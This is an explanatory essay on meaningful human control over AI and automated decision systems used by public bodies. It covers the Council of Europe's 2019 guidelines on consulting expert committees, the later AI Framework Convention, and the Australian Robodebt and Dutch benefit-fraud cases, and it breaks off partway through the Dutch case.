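# Human control over AI systems and the consultation of independent expert committees on human rights

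## What human control over a deployed AI system means

Human control over an AI system is people's ability to shape, correct or stop what the system does and the effects it has. It matters most where public bodies use such systems to help decide who receives a benefit, whom the police search or who may stay in a country. Many laws and policies now require people to play some part in such decisions, and the Council of Europe guidelines of 2019 also recommend that developers consult independent expert committees on human rights. There is much less agreement on what the human part must consist of.

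A cleaner with two part-time jobs receives a housing allowance from her city. Her wages vary from month to month, and she reports them correctly. The city's benefits office gives every claim a fraud score between 0 and 100, using a model that a software company trained on the files of past investigations. Any claim above 80 goes to a caseworker, who can suspend payment. The cleaner's claim scores 87. The caseworker has sixty files to review that day, with six minutes for each. He sees her score but not the reasons for it, and he presses "confirm", which stops her allowance.

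The software company, which builds the system, is the developer (the EU's AI Act calls it the provider). The city, which uses the system on people, is the deployer. The cleaner is the affected person and the caseworker is the reviewer. The caseworker's task is human oversight, which means watching the system in use and intervening when it goes wrong. It is doubtful whether he has meaningful human control, which is control that can change outcomes in practice. If no human has a meaningful part in the suspension, it is a solely automated decision, and data protection law has special rules for such decisions.

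Before the launch, the city could have carried out an impact assessment, a structured examination of the harm the model could do. It could also have shown its plans to an expert committee, a group of specialists from outside the project. The committee's advice would be rights-based if the committee judged the model against legally recognised human rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, and not only against the company's ethical principles.

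### Three kinds of control

The cleaner, the caseworker and the city could each have a different kind of control. The cleaner has control if she can know that a model scored her claim, object, and appeal to someone who can reverse the result. The caseworker has control if they can override a score. The city has control if it can change the system or withdraw it, by moving the threshold, having the company retrain the model, or going back to random checks.

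Any one of these forms of control can exist without the others. If the cleaner gets a letter about the model, appeals and wins after four months, she has had control, but the caseworker still sees only scores and the model keeps flagging other people with irregular wages. If the caseworker instead rings her employer and rejects the flag, he has had control, but she never learns that a model scored her, and the city learns nothing from his rejections unless someone records them. If the city's statisticians notice the pattern at the end of the year and switch the model off, they protect future claimants but don't help her with the rent she could not pay in March.

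Crick (2026) argues in *Human rights in the loop* that notice, reasons, challenge and redress for the people affected should be part of a system's design, alongside monitoring and technical intervention, although they serve a different purpose. Crick is a UK government science adviser but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data, has separate entries for accessible appeals, a reviewer's written power to override, and "stop-the-line" authority. Under this authority, a reviewer who suspects a systemic fault can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, which gives part of the institution's control to the people likely to see a fault first.

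An expert committee has none of these powers by itself, and its advice changes an outcome only if the institution it advises acts on it. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a review of common mistakes about human oversight.

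### In, on and over the loop

A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, as the caseworker does. If the system suspended payments by itself and he monitored it, stepping in when a case looked unusual, he would be on the loop. The head of the benefits office, who sets the model's aims and reads the quarterly figures on wrongful suspensions, is over the loop.

Writers use these terms differently. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone involved in a single algorithmic decision as in the loop, including people whom others would place on it. They deliberately do not require the person to be effective, because the laws they survey often put people into a process without ensuring they can do the job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead divide oversight into layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs.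 Systemic oversight examines results collected over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesign, so it most resembles control over the loop. A separate compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties.

Whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If its task is to move the cabin up and down, no human is in the loop, since lifts no longer have operators, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop. In the benefits office, the caseworker is in the loop for suspending payments, but nobody is in the loop for choosing which claims to examine, because the model does that alone. The city could therefore truthfully report a human in the loop and leave out the step that brought the cleaner under suspicion.

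Even the caseworker may add little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence points against it. The cleaner's payslips are in her file and match what she declared, but he still confirms the flag. He need not be lazy to do this. If nine flags in ten are right, a caseworker who confirms all sixty makes only six errors, and finding them would take a hard day's work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the bias is especially likely with systems that perform well, because it is then rational to turn one's attention to other tasks. A long run without bad consequences can produce what psychologists call "learned carelessness". People also make the opposite mistake and override sound outputs because they trust their own judgement too much.

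The EDPS regards a decision as equivalent in effect to an automated one when the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. This is a practical judgement, not a legal interpretation, but it explains why a reviewer's signature is weak evidence of human control.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British organisation Article 36 introduced it in 2013 as a requirement for individual attacks. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) describes how the phrase then spread to vehicles, medicine and decision-support systems.

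*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), one of the leading accounts of the idea, starts from the observation that a person can be in the loop without having control. Someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on, for example, decides nothing. The paper builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. It extends these two requirements from a single mind to an arrangement of people and machines, and calls them tracking and tracing, respectively.

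Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. This includes how it would respond if the circumstances were different, so good results alone do not establish tracking. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without error by relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

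In the benefits office, the reason for suspending an allowance is that a claimant has deliberately misreported her income. For the model to track that reason, two things have to hold:

- If a claimant had misreported, the model would flag the claim.
- If she had not, the model would leave the claim alone, whether her wages were steady or irregular and whether she had one job or two.

The cleaner's case does not meet the second condition. Suppose that past investigators spent much of their time on people with irregular wages, and the model learned to flag irregularity, which corresponds to the snow in the other example. The city could ask for a better model, or it could stop scoring claims with variable wages. The second option changes the model's surroundings, much as a separate lane can keep an automated car away from cyclists it cannot handle.

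A system can track the relevant human reasons without being good, because those reasons may be bad. They may also belong to managers or legislators rather than the reviewer. If the city's leaders want quick savings and accept that honest claimants will lose money, a crude model could track their reasons well. The account can therefore show that people are in control, but showing that they respect anyone's rights requires a separate, rights-based test.

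Tracing connects the system's behaviour to a person. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may rightly hold him or her to account. For example, the company's engineers may know that the scores are unreliable for people with irregular wages but assume that caseworkers make the real decisions. The caseworker may know that complaints will come to him but think the score is more exact than it is. In that case nobody meets both requirements, which leaves a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can properly answer.

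The head of the benefits office could close the gap by studying the test results in an impact assessment, approving the threshold and accepting that she must explain wrongful suspensions. She would not need to see the cleaner's file. A drunk driver is likewise responsible for a crash because he chose to drink, even if he could no longer control the car when it crashed. But neither tracking nor tracing gives the cleaner any power, and a city could satisfy both without telling her that the model exists.

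Both conditions are also hard to measure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) concede that the relevant reasons, the people whose reasons count and how responsive a system must be all vary with context. Later work has tried to make the account more usable. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to remove an ambiguity in it, and *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio) tries to turn tracking into design requirements for cars that switch between human and automatic driving. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) still finds no universally accepted definition of meaningful human control and no consensus on how to apply it. Abbink and colleagues, who include Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, call its precise meaning an open question.

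The objection seems right in part. The city can test tracking to some degree by running the cleaner's claim through the model twice, once with irregular wages and once with steady ones, and comparing the scores. It has no such test for whether a manager understands that she will have to answer for the result, and no test can settle which reasons should count. Tracking and tracing are more useful for finding where control is missing than for certifying that a system has enough of it.

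### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues offer a more practical test for the reviewer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a reviewer is effective if and only if he or she meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | The caseworker's position |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | He has a "reject" button, which counts only if payment then continues |
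| Epistemic access | The reviewer knows enough about the risk, the system and the possible interventions | He sees a score of 87, no reasons, and has six minutes |
| Self-control | The reviewer can choose a course of action and carry it through, with attention intact | By the fiftieth file he is tired and confirms by habit |
| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to reduce the risk and gives due weight to other people's interests | If his office has a target for money recovered, it pulls him the other way |

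Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work. Formal authority to override a system can also give less influence than it seems to. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and unclear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

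Self-control depends partly on how an organisation designs the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links it to stimulating work and real autonomy. Sterz and colleagues also discuss letting reviewers form their own view of a case before they see the output, so that the score does not influence how they read the file.

Moral responsibility requires exactly the first three conditions, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. A caseworker who lacks the power or the information to prevent a wrongful suspension is therefore not responsible for it, even if his name is on the decision. People in that position seem to sense this. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves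 and the drone's crash.

These four conditions are the criteria for assessing the cases that follow. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately keep words such as "sufficient" vague, leaving open how much is enough in a given setting. They think the definition could also fit roles other than the reviewer's. It extends naturally to the cleaner, because an appeal is of little use if she does not know about the model or if the appeal body cannot restore her allowance.

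### Why people want control

Different reasons for wanting a human in the process can lead to different arrangements. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind, only some of which concern accuracy. The roles include correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the affected person, allocating liability, slowing a process down and preserving jobs.

The most familiar purpose of human control is correcting errors. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread. If people didn't answer, it began taking their tax refunds and wages without human involvement. An audit later found an error rate of 93%, compared with 44% for fraud findings where a human reviewer took part. The comparison is rough because the figures come from real cases, not an experiment, but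 even if human review accounts for the whole difference, it left many errors uncorrected.

After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination. If the aim is fewer errors, rebuilding or withdrawing the system looks like the better remedy. The EDPS advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Accuracy can even be a reason to limit human involvement. Abbink and colleagues note that machines sometimes outperform people, and that giving them more independence can then improve safety.

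On the view that dignity requires a conversation, the city must, before it stops the cleaner's payments, give her a chance to explain her case to a person who listens, even if such hearings do not make its decisions more accurate. A caseworker who corrects her file without speaking to her fixes the error but does not give her that chance.

Responsibility requires someone with enough knowledge and power to answer for the system, and the head of the office may be better placed to do this than anyone who reads individual files. Making the caseworker answerable instead can make errors less likely to be corrected. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after each override may accept a bad output if they doubt that they could explain themselves well.

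## The Council of Europe guidelines of 2019

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. On 25 January 2019, the committee of its 1981 data protection treaty, Convention 108, adopted guidelines on AI. The Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019) contains the guidelines and the report they are based on, by Alessandro Mantelero, a professor of private law at the Polytechnic University of Turin.

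The guidelines are not binding. The committee offers them as baseline measures for governments, developers, manufacturers and service providers, and they do not change existing duties under the two conventions. Part I contains general guidance, part II is for companies that make or supply AI, and part III is for legislators and policy makers. No part is specifically for public bodies that buy and use AI, such as a city that uses a purchased fraud model on benefit claimants. The nearest provision is III.2, which says that public buyers should impose duties of transparency, prior assessment and continued vigilance on their suppliers.

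The committee changed the wording considerably in the last three months. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) date from 17 October, and a revised draft with the same title followed on 30 November.

### Control for the claimant and the caseworker

Under provision I.6, AI applications should allow "meaningful control by data subjects" over the processing of data and its effects on individuals and society. A data subject is the person whose data a system processes, such as the cleaner in the housing allowance example. The committee's November draft gave control to "users" instead, and in a benefits office the user could well be the city. It also extended control to the purposes of the processing, so a claimant might have used it to contest whether the city should search her wage records for fraud at all. The final version omits the purposes and changes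 "must" to "should".

The committee does not define "meaningful". No individual can achieve part of what I.6 describes, since the cleaner cannot control how a fraud model affects a whole city. Provision III.8 addresses this collective side by recommending that individuals and groups be informed and involved in the debate on AI's role in decisions that affect them. The committee had gone much further in October, when it proposed a right for individuals and communities to "freely decide" that role.

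Provision II.8 is closer to a legal rule. Developers should design their products to protect people from significant decisions "based solely on automated processing, without having their views taken into consideration". Neither draft contained this clause. It repeats a right in Article 9 of Convention 108+, the modernised version of the treaty. If the model stopped payments by itself, the cleaner should therefore be able to give her side. But in the example a caseworker presses "confirm", so the city could reply that the decision is not solely automated.

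Mantelero anticipates that reply in his report. He writes that the presence of a human decision maker is not enough, because algorithms seem mathematically objective and the people who use them are often junior and may fear sanctions if they ignore a result. He would ask whether the decision maker is effectively free to decide otherwise. The caseworker, who has six minutes and no reasons for the score, probably is not. However, the report gives Mantelero's own views, and the committee did not write his test into II.8. II.8 also does not specify who must consider the affected person's views, so a developer could build a web form that feeds the cleaner's explanation back into the model and argue that this was enough.

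Provision III.4 concerns the caseworker. The committee warns legislators that people may rely too much on AI or fear to challenge it, and advises preserving their freedom not to follow its recommendations. Both drafts had mentioned only the fear of liability. The final wording is broader and also covers a caseworker who worries about his manager rather than a lawsuit. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for an effective reviewer, and III.4 mainly supports one of them, causal power. It gives the caseworker no extra time or information. Under II.11 the cleaner should be able to obtain the reasoning behind her score, but no provision gives the caseworker the same right.

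In II.9, the committee also encourages developers to offer "feasible alternatives to AI applications" so that users can choose. This works for consumer products. Mantelero writes of a "zero option", such as the right to buy a version of a device without smart features. It works badly for fraud detection, because if a city let claimants opt out of checks, fraudsters would be the first to do so. The realistic alternative is to check a random sample of all claims, which only the city can choose to do. Mantelero allows for this too, since his zero option extends to a community's decision about whether to use AI. He thinks discussing that decision is particularly necessary where human decision makers cannot oversee a system effectively.

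### Consultation, and how far it is a requirement

Provision II.6 recommends independent committees of experts from a range of fields, who can detect bias and help developers design applications that respect human rights. It also recommends working with independent academic institutions. II.7 favours risk assessments in which the people a system may affect take an active part. Under III.5, developers should consult supervisory authorities, mainly the data protection regulators, when a system could have a significant impact on human rights. III.7 calls for "appropriate mechanisms" to ensure that expert committees are independent.

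| Subject | 17 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 | 25 January 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert committees | "should be involved in AI development" | Developers "may be supported by" them | Developers are "encouraged to set up and consult" them |
| Checks on the committees | Data protection authorities "should be empowered to scrutinise" company committees | "Appropriate mechanisms" for independence | Same as in November |
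| Affected people's part in risk assessment | "should be adopted" | "should be considered" | "should be encouraged" |
| Decision makers' freedom not to follow AI | "crucial" to preserve | "shall" be preserved | "should" be preserved |
| Solely automated decisions | No provision | No provision | Design should ensure that people's views count |

The October version had the strongest wording on expert committees, although it did not specify who had to involve them. The wording became much weaker in November and was later partly strengthened. The final version identifies developers as the ones to act and specifies the action, but they are only "encouraged" to take it.

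Removing the power to scrutinise committees seems to matter more than the change of verb. Under the October draft, a data protection authority could have examined a company's committee when shortcomings in its independence, abilities or decisions affected data processing. Mantelero's report contains a similar suggestion. The final version does not require anyone in particular to check whether a committee is independent, even though the developer who sets it up has an obvious interest in the result.

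The committee therefore does not require developers to consult experts, or even state that they should. It recommends human control and consultation with regulators in firmer terms. A government could still make consulting experts compulsory by statute or in its contracts with suppliers. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires peer review for some systems.

### Experts in place of the public

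According to II.6, expert committees may be particularly important where competing interests and rights make transparency and public involvement difficult. The guideline's examples are crime prevention and detection, and "predictive justice", the use of software to forecast matters such as the outcome of court cases.

Mantelero notes that transparency may obstruct some work, such as predictive policing, and that disclosure can also conflict with intellectual property rights or expose other people's data. If a police force uses a model to decide which streets to patrol against burglary and publishes tomorrow's map, burglars can go elsewhere. But if the map stays secret, residents cannot check whether their street is on it because it has many burglaries or because officers have always recorded more there. A committee with confidential access could check for them.

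This reasoning is sound for technical faults. Experts could find that the developer trained the model on another city's population or built it for a different purpose. Mantelero cites PredPol, which predicts crime hotspots using an algorithm that came from earthquake prediction. But residents know things that the data do not contain, for example that their neighbours stopped reporting burglaries years ago. They also have to live with the patrols, and a committee of lawyers and statisticians cannot consent for them. Mantelero accepts that some analysis "is impossible without engaging the target communities or groups".

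The force also has to keep less secret than the argument implies. Tomorrow's map has to stay secret, but the force can publish the model's purpose, the kinds of data it uses and how often it was wrong last year. Even where a body can't disclose how an algorithm works, Mantelero thinks it can explain why it chose such a complex tool. If the force shows these facts only to its committee, it replaces public scrutiny unnecessarily. If the committee's advice is also secret, residents have to trust the committee as well as the force.

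Experts are thus a reasonable substitute for the public only on the part that must stay secret. For public bodies in general, Mantelero wants safeguards beyond committees and audits, including a critical examination of whether the agency needs the system. He is concerned that citizens depend on essential services and have much less power than the administration. Some police forces, including West Midlands Police in England, have nevertheless made committees a central safeguard.

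### Mantelero's expert committees

Mantelero's report says committees could work at two levels. National committees would give general guidance, much as bioethics committees do, but might overlap with data protection authorities. Company committees would advise on particular systems, which causes less overlap but raises doubts about independence and conflicts of interest. He wants members with legal, ethical or sociological expertise as well as knowledge of the relevant field, partly because developers may miss the social consequences of their decisions. A mixed committee may also notice bias that comes from who the developers are, for instance if few are women.

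In later work he made such committees part of a human rights, ethical and social impact assessment, or HRESIA. The human rights assessment comes first. The law largely sets the standard for it, and the experts help to plan it and estimate the level of risk. If the system passes and has social or ethical effects, a second assessment can deal with them. Experts have more discretion at this stage because no law lists a community's values, and they often need to talk to its members to learn them.

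The second assessment is mainly about acceptability and substitution. Acceptability matters because a community may reject a form of predictive policing even if it is lawful. Substitution means considering whether something else would serve the purpose better. Mantelero gives the example of AI video surveillance, where the authorities might reduce crime more by spending the same money on social aid. In the benefits office, a clearer form for people with irregular wages might prevent more wrong payments than a fraud score.

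The line between the two stages is less clear than it appears in the model. Whether a fraud detection system intrudes on privacy more than its purpose justifies is a human rights question, but to answer it, experts must judge how much weight to give privacy and public money. They will therefore exercise discretion in the first stage too. Considering rights first is still useful, because a company then cannot offset a violation of someone's rights against a social benefit.

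In Mantelero's model, an expert committee could be mandatory for AI systems run by public bodies, because citizens usually can't opt out of them. An agency with many similar systems might keep a permanent committee. Companies could set up committees voluntarily. An adviser inside the organisation could take difficult cases to the committee and bring its advice back to the developers, who may pay little attention to outsiders they rarely meet.

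Much of this comes from medicine and research. In the European Union, a clinical trial cannot begin without a favourable review by an ethics committee. The agency that manages European Research Council grants has ethics panels that can approve a project, attach conditions, order later checks or reject it. But they review projects after scientific panels have selected them, which encourages applicants to treat ethics as a final hurdle. Mantelero concludes that AI committees should start work when design starts and return as the system changes. He does not settle whether their decisions should be binding. Binding decisions have more effect, but developers may then leave all thinking about rights to the committee.

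Mantelero warns against entrusting the assessment to experts alone. Affected people may see harms that specialists overlook, and their participation gives the process democratic legitimacy, which expertise cannot provide. They can sit on the committee as lay members or contribute through interviews, focus groups and public consultations, preferably while the organisation can still decide not to use AI. But volunteers tend to be richer and better educated than the people a welfare or policing system affects most, and an organisation can steer a consultation towards the result it wants. His report adds that decision makers must not use participation to escape responsibility. The same caution applies to a city that defends a bad model by pointing to its experts.

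### Six questions for any committee

An organisation can follow II.6 to the letter and set up a committee that changes nothing. Six questions help to tell whether a committee is likely to have any effect:

1. Who appoints it? Under II.6 the developer does. Company boards such as those at Axon and Google raise this question most sharply, because a company that chooses the members can also choose to replace them. Fixed terms and a protected budget would give III.7 some content.
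2. When does the organisation consult it? Before the city signs a contract for the fraud model, a committee can advise against buying it. After the launch it can usually only suggest repairs, although it should still see the system again when the model or its use changes.
3. What may it see? With error rates for different groups and a record of the caseworkers' overrides, it could discover the problem with irregular wages. It could not do so from the supplier's presentation.
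4. Does anyone publish its advice? If not, the cleaner has no way of learning that experts warned the city about claims like hers. A police force may need to remove operational details first.
5. Does the organisation owe it a reply? A duty to answer in writing, with reasons, does not force the city to agree, but it makes it harder to ignore a warning.
6. Can it stop a system? An ethics committee for clinical trials can prevent a trial from starting, whereas Ofqual's advisory group had no such power over the exam algorithm.

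Guideline III.7 partly answers the first question, and II.6 implies an answer to the second by mentioning design. The guidelines do not address the other four. A committee can be useful without having every power. A right to see the data and publish its findings may achieve more than a formal veto that its members are reluctant to use. But without access, publication or a duty to reply, the effect of even excellent advice depends entirely on the goodwill of the organisation that receives it.

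### The Framework Convention and HUDERIA

The Council of Europe later negotiated a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It covers AI systems generally, not only their use of personal data, and it binds the states that ratify it. Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, finds that the treaty contains no explicit duty of human oversight, although the 2019 guidelines included provisions on human control.

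The negotiators removed the duty of human review from the treaty in stages. In 2021 the preparatory committee wanted a mandatory right to human review of decisions that public bodies take with AI. The first draft of the treaty, in June 2022, included such a right, along with the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human. By July 2023 the right to review was gone from the safeguards. By December the option was gone too, and only a bracketed reference to the "importance" of human review or oversight remained, which the negotiators then removed. They met in private, so the official record does not explain why. Amoroso cites press reports that states from outside the Council of Europe, above all the United States, pressed for weaker language. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously asked for human review to be restored.

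Article 15 now calls for "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly affects human rights. The treaty's Explanatory Report adds that these "should, for instance, include human oversight", with reviewers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. Amoroso considers whether this commentary could make oversight compulsory. Under the general rules for interpreting treaties, an explanatory report by government experts can sometimes count as part of a treaty's context. But the drafters expressly denied that their report was an authoritative interpretation. It can therefore help clarify the vague words of Article 15 but cannot add a duty to them, and the word "should" indicates that human oversight is preferred rather than compulsory.

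Amoroso nevertheless thinks that human rights law requires human oversight for another reason. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that states have positive obligations, meaning they must act to reduce foreseeable risks to people's rights. The idea developed around dangers such as hazardous industry. AI systems that make or inform decisions about rights also create a foreseeable risk, partly because they make strange errors that even their developers may not understand. A human can catch some of these errors because people grasp what a decision means and, as he puts it, do not fail in the same way as machines. He concludes that technical safeguards cannot at present replace human oversight, so states must require it.

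The argument for a duty to reduce the risk is persuasive, but it supports human oversight only if oversight works. In Michigan, human review left many errors in place. Amoroso himself warns that time pressure, deference to superiors and the punishment of mistakes can reduce oversight to rubber-stamping. If so, a state would not meet its obligation by having a caseworker review every score. It would have to give caseworkers the means to review scores properly, find a safeguard that works better, or not use the system. His argument supports a duty to protect people effectively more clearly than a duty to have a human in the loop.

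The treaty retains consultation in a different form. The "oversight" in Article 8 is institutional and, according to the Explanatory Report, can include independent audits and review boards. An expert committee could provide this oversight, but the treaty does not require one. Article 16 requires states to have a framework for managing risks and impacts, which includes considering, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake. This requirement is closer to II.7 of the guidelines than to II.6.

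In November 2024, the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted a method for such assessments called HUDERIA, short for the human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment. States are free to use other methods. HUDERIA has four elements. The first is an analysis of the context, to map the possible risks and determine whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem. The second is engagement with stakeholders, to check that analysis against the experience of those affected. The third is an assessment of how serious and how likely the harms are, and the fourth is a plan to prevent or remedy them.

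In the benefits office, the first step could lead the city to ask why it needs a fraud score, and the second could lead it to consult claimants with irregular wages before the model flags them. HUDERIA gives affected people a more clearly defined role than the 2019 guidelines did, but it does not give them or an expert committee the power to stop a system.

The treaty was not yet in force in mid-2026. According to the Council of Europe (2026), Albania became its 21st signatory on 15 June, but only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member.

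Convention 108+ is closer to entering into force. The Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026) puts the threshold at 38 ratifications, and even then the treaty will apply only among the states that have ratified it. More than seven years after the committee wrote II.8 into its guidelines, the treaty right behind that provision still needed four more ratifications to take effect.

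## Benefit debts and fraud scores in Australia and the Netherlands

During the 2010s, benefit agencies in Australia and the Netherlands wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people after computers picked out their files. Australia's Department of Human Services took officials out of most debt decisions under a scheme later known as Robodebt. The Dutch benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, had an official examine every childcare benefit claim that its risk model selected, but reportedly did not tell the official why the claim had been selected. The phrase "based solely on automated processing" in provision II.8 of the Council of Europe guidelines describes much of Robodebt but does not clearly describe the Dutch decisions.

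### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, so someone who is out of work can get help even if she earned well a few months earlier. Recipients reported their earnings to Human Services. Employers told the Australian Taxation Office what they had paid each recipient, as one sum for the tax year or for a shorter period of employment. From 2015 Human Services matched the two sets of records and asked recipients to explain any difference. If a recipient did not explain the difference or agreed with the tax office's figure, the department spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

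For example, a shop assistant might earn $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose her job and live on benefits for 13 fortnights with no earnings. She reports her income correctly. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, and averaging turns this into $500 for each of the 26 fortnights. Under a simple hypothetical benefit rule, she could earn $100 a fortnight without losing anything, and each further dollar would reduce her payment by 50 cents.

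| | What happened | What averaging shows |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while working | $1,000 | $500 |
| Income per fortnight while on benefits | $0 | $500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight on benefits | $0 | $200 |
| Debt for 13 fortnights | $0 | $2,600 |
| Debt with the scheme's 10% penalty | $0 | $2,860 |

The $13,000 and the division are both correct, but the debt is false because the benefit depends on what she earned in the fortnights when she claimed, and she earned nothing in them.

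Averaging gives a correct result only if a person earned about the same in every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, explains on Austaxpolicy that this is unlikely for people who do not work standard full-time hours, and for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones, and just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

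Robodebt was a simple calculation that programmers wrote, not a model trained on past cases. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) notes that algorithms learned from data tend to behave far less predictably than hand-programmed ones, so Robodebt should have been easier to control. Anyone could find its mistake by hand, and many people did within months of the full launch, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. People can evidently fail to correct a system they understand, and a more explainable model would not have helped. The three kinds of control therefore matter as much here as for a trained model.

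### Who had to disprove the debt

Human Services had long used data matching to choose about 20,000 files a year for review, those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer then checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained, required the employer to give more specific payment details. Officers seldom used averaging, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed.

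The Commission's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, lists five changes to this practice. Human Services began to treat the tax figure as enough to raise a debt, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. It left recipients to find evidence against the figure, and it applied averaging automatically when they did not. It aimed to run most cases online, with as few staff as possible. It also went back about five years, instead of checking one year at a time as before.

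The shop assistant might therefore have had to produce payslips from years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Her employer might have gone out of business. She could not easily phone anyone, because staff had deliberately left the compliance division's number out of the letters. If she logged on and correctly confirmed that she had earned $13,000 that year, the system used her answer to create the debt without warning her. The debt notice did not explain the calculation.

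Many people never saw a letter, because the department wrote to addresses it had held for years. About 60% of those in the 2015 pilots did not respond. Human Services nevertheless expanded the scheme in September 2016, from a trial with around 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system. The department could take their tax refunds, and some people first heard of a debt from a debt collector. The Commission took evidence from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide while caught up in the scheme, and was confident that these were not the only such deaths.

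### Legal advice, the courts and the settlements

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed a briefing that said the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Commission found this statement false. It also found that Morrison had allowed the proposal to mislead Cabinet, because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared.

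When criticism grew in early 2017, a Social Services lawyer wrote a second advice that accepted averaging "as a last resort", without citing a statute or a case. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Social Services paid the firm's invoice but left the advice in draft and did not act on it.

Two recipients ended the practice by going to the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services tried to avoid a ruling in the first case, Masterton, by recalculating the debt. The parties settled the second case, Amato, in November, and the court declared that a decision-maker could not conclude from averaged tax data that a debt existed. By then the Solicitor-General had given the government similar advice, and that month the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. In 2020 it promised to refund $746 million to about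 381,000 people and to cancel $1.751 billion of debts. It had budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion, but the Commission estimated that the scheme had a net cost of about $565 million.

The refunds only returned people's own money, and compensation took longer. A class action led to payments of about $112 million in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the Commission's report. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of $3,800 each.

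### The Dutch risk model

In the Netherlands, about 583,000 households receive childcare benefit. The agency pays in advance and checks later, so parents who received too much have to repay the excess. From 2011, political choices led the agency to focus more on fraud, especially after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. In 2013, the agency introduced a risk classification model for childcare and rent benefits.

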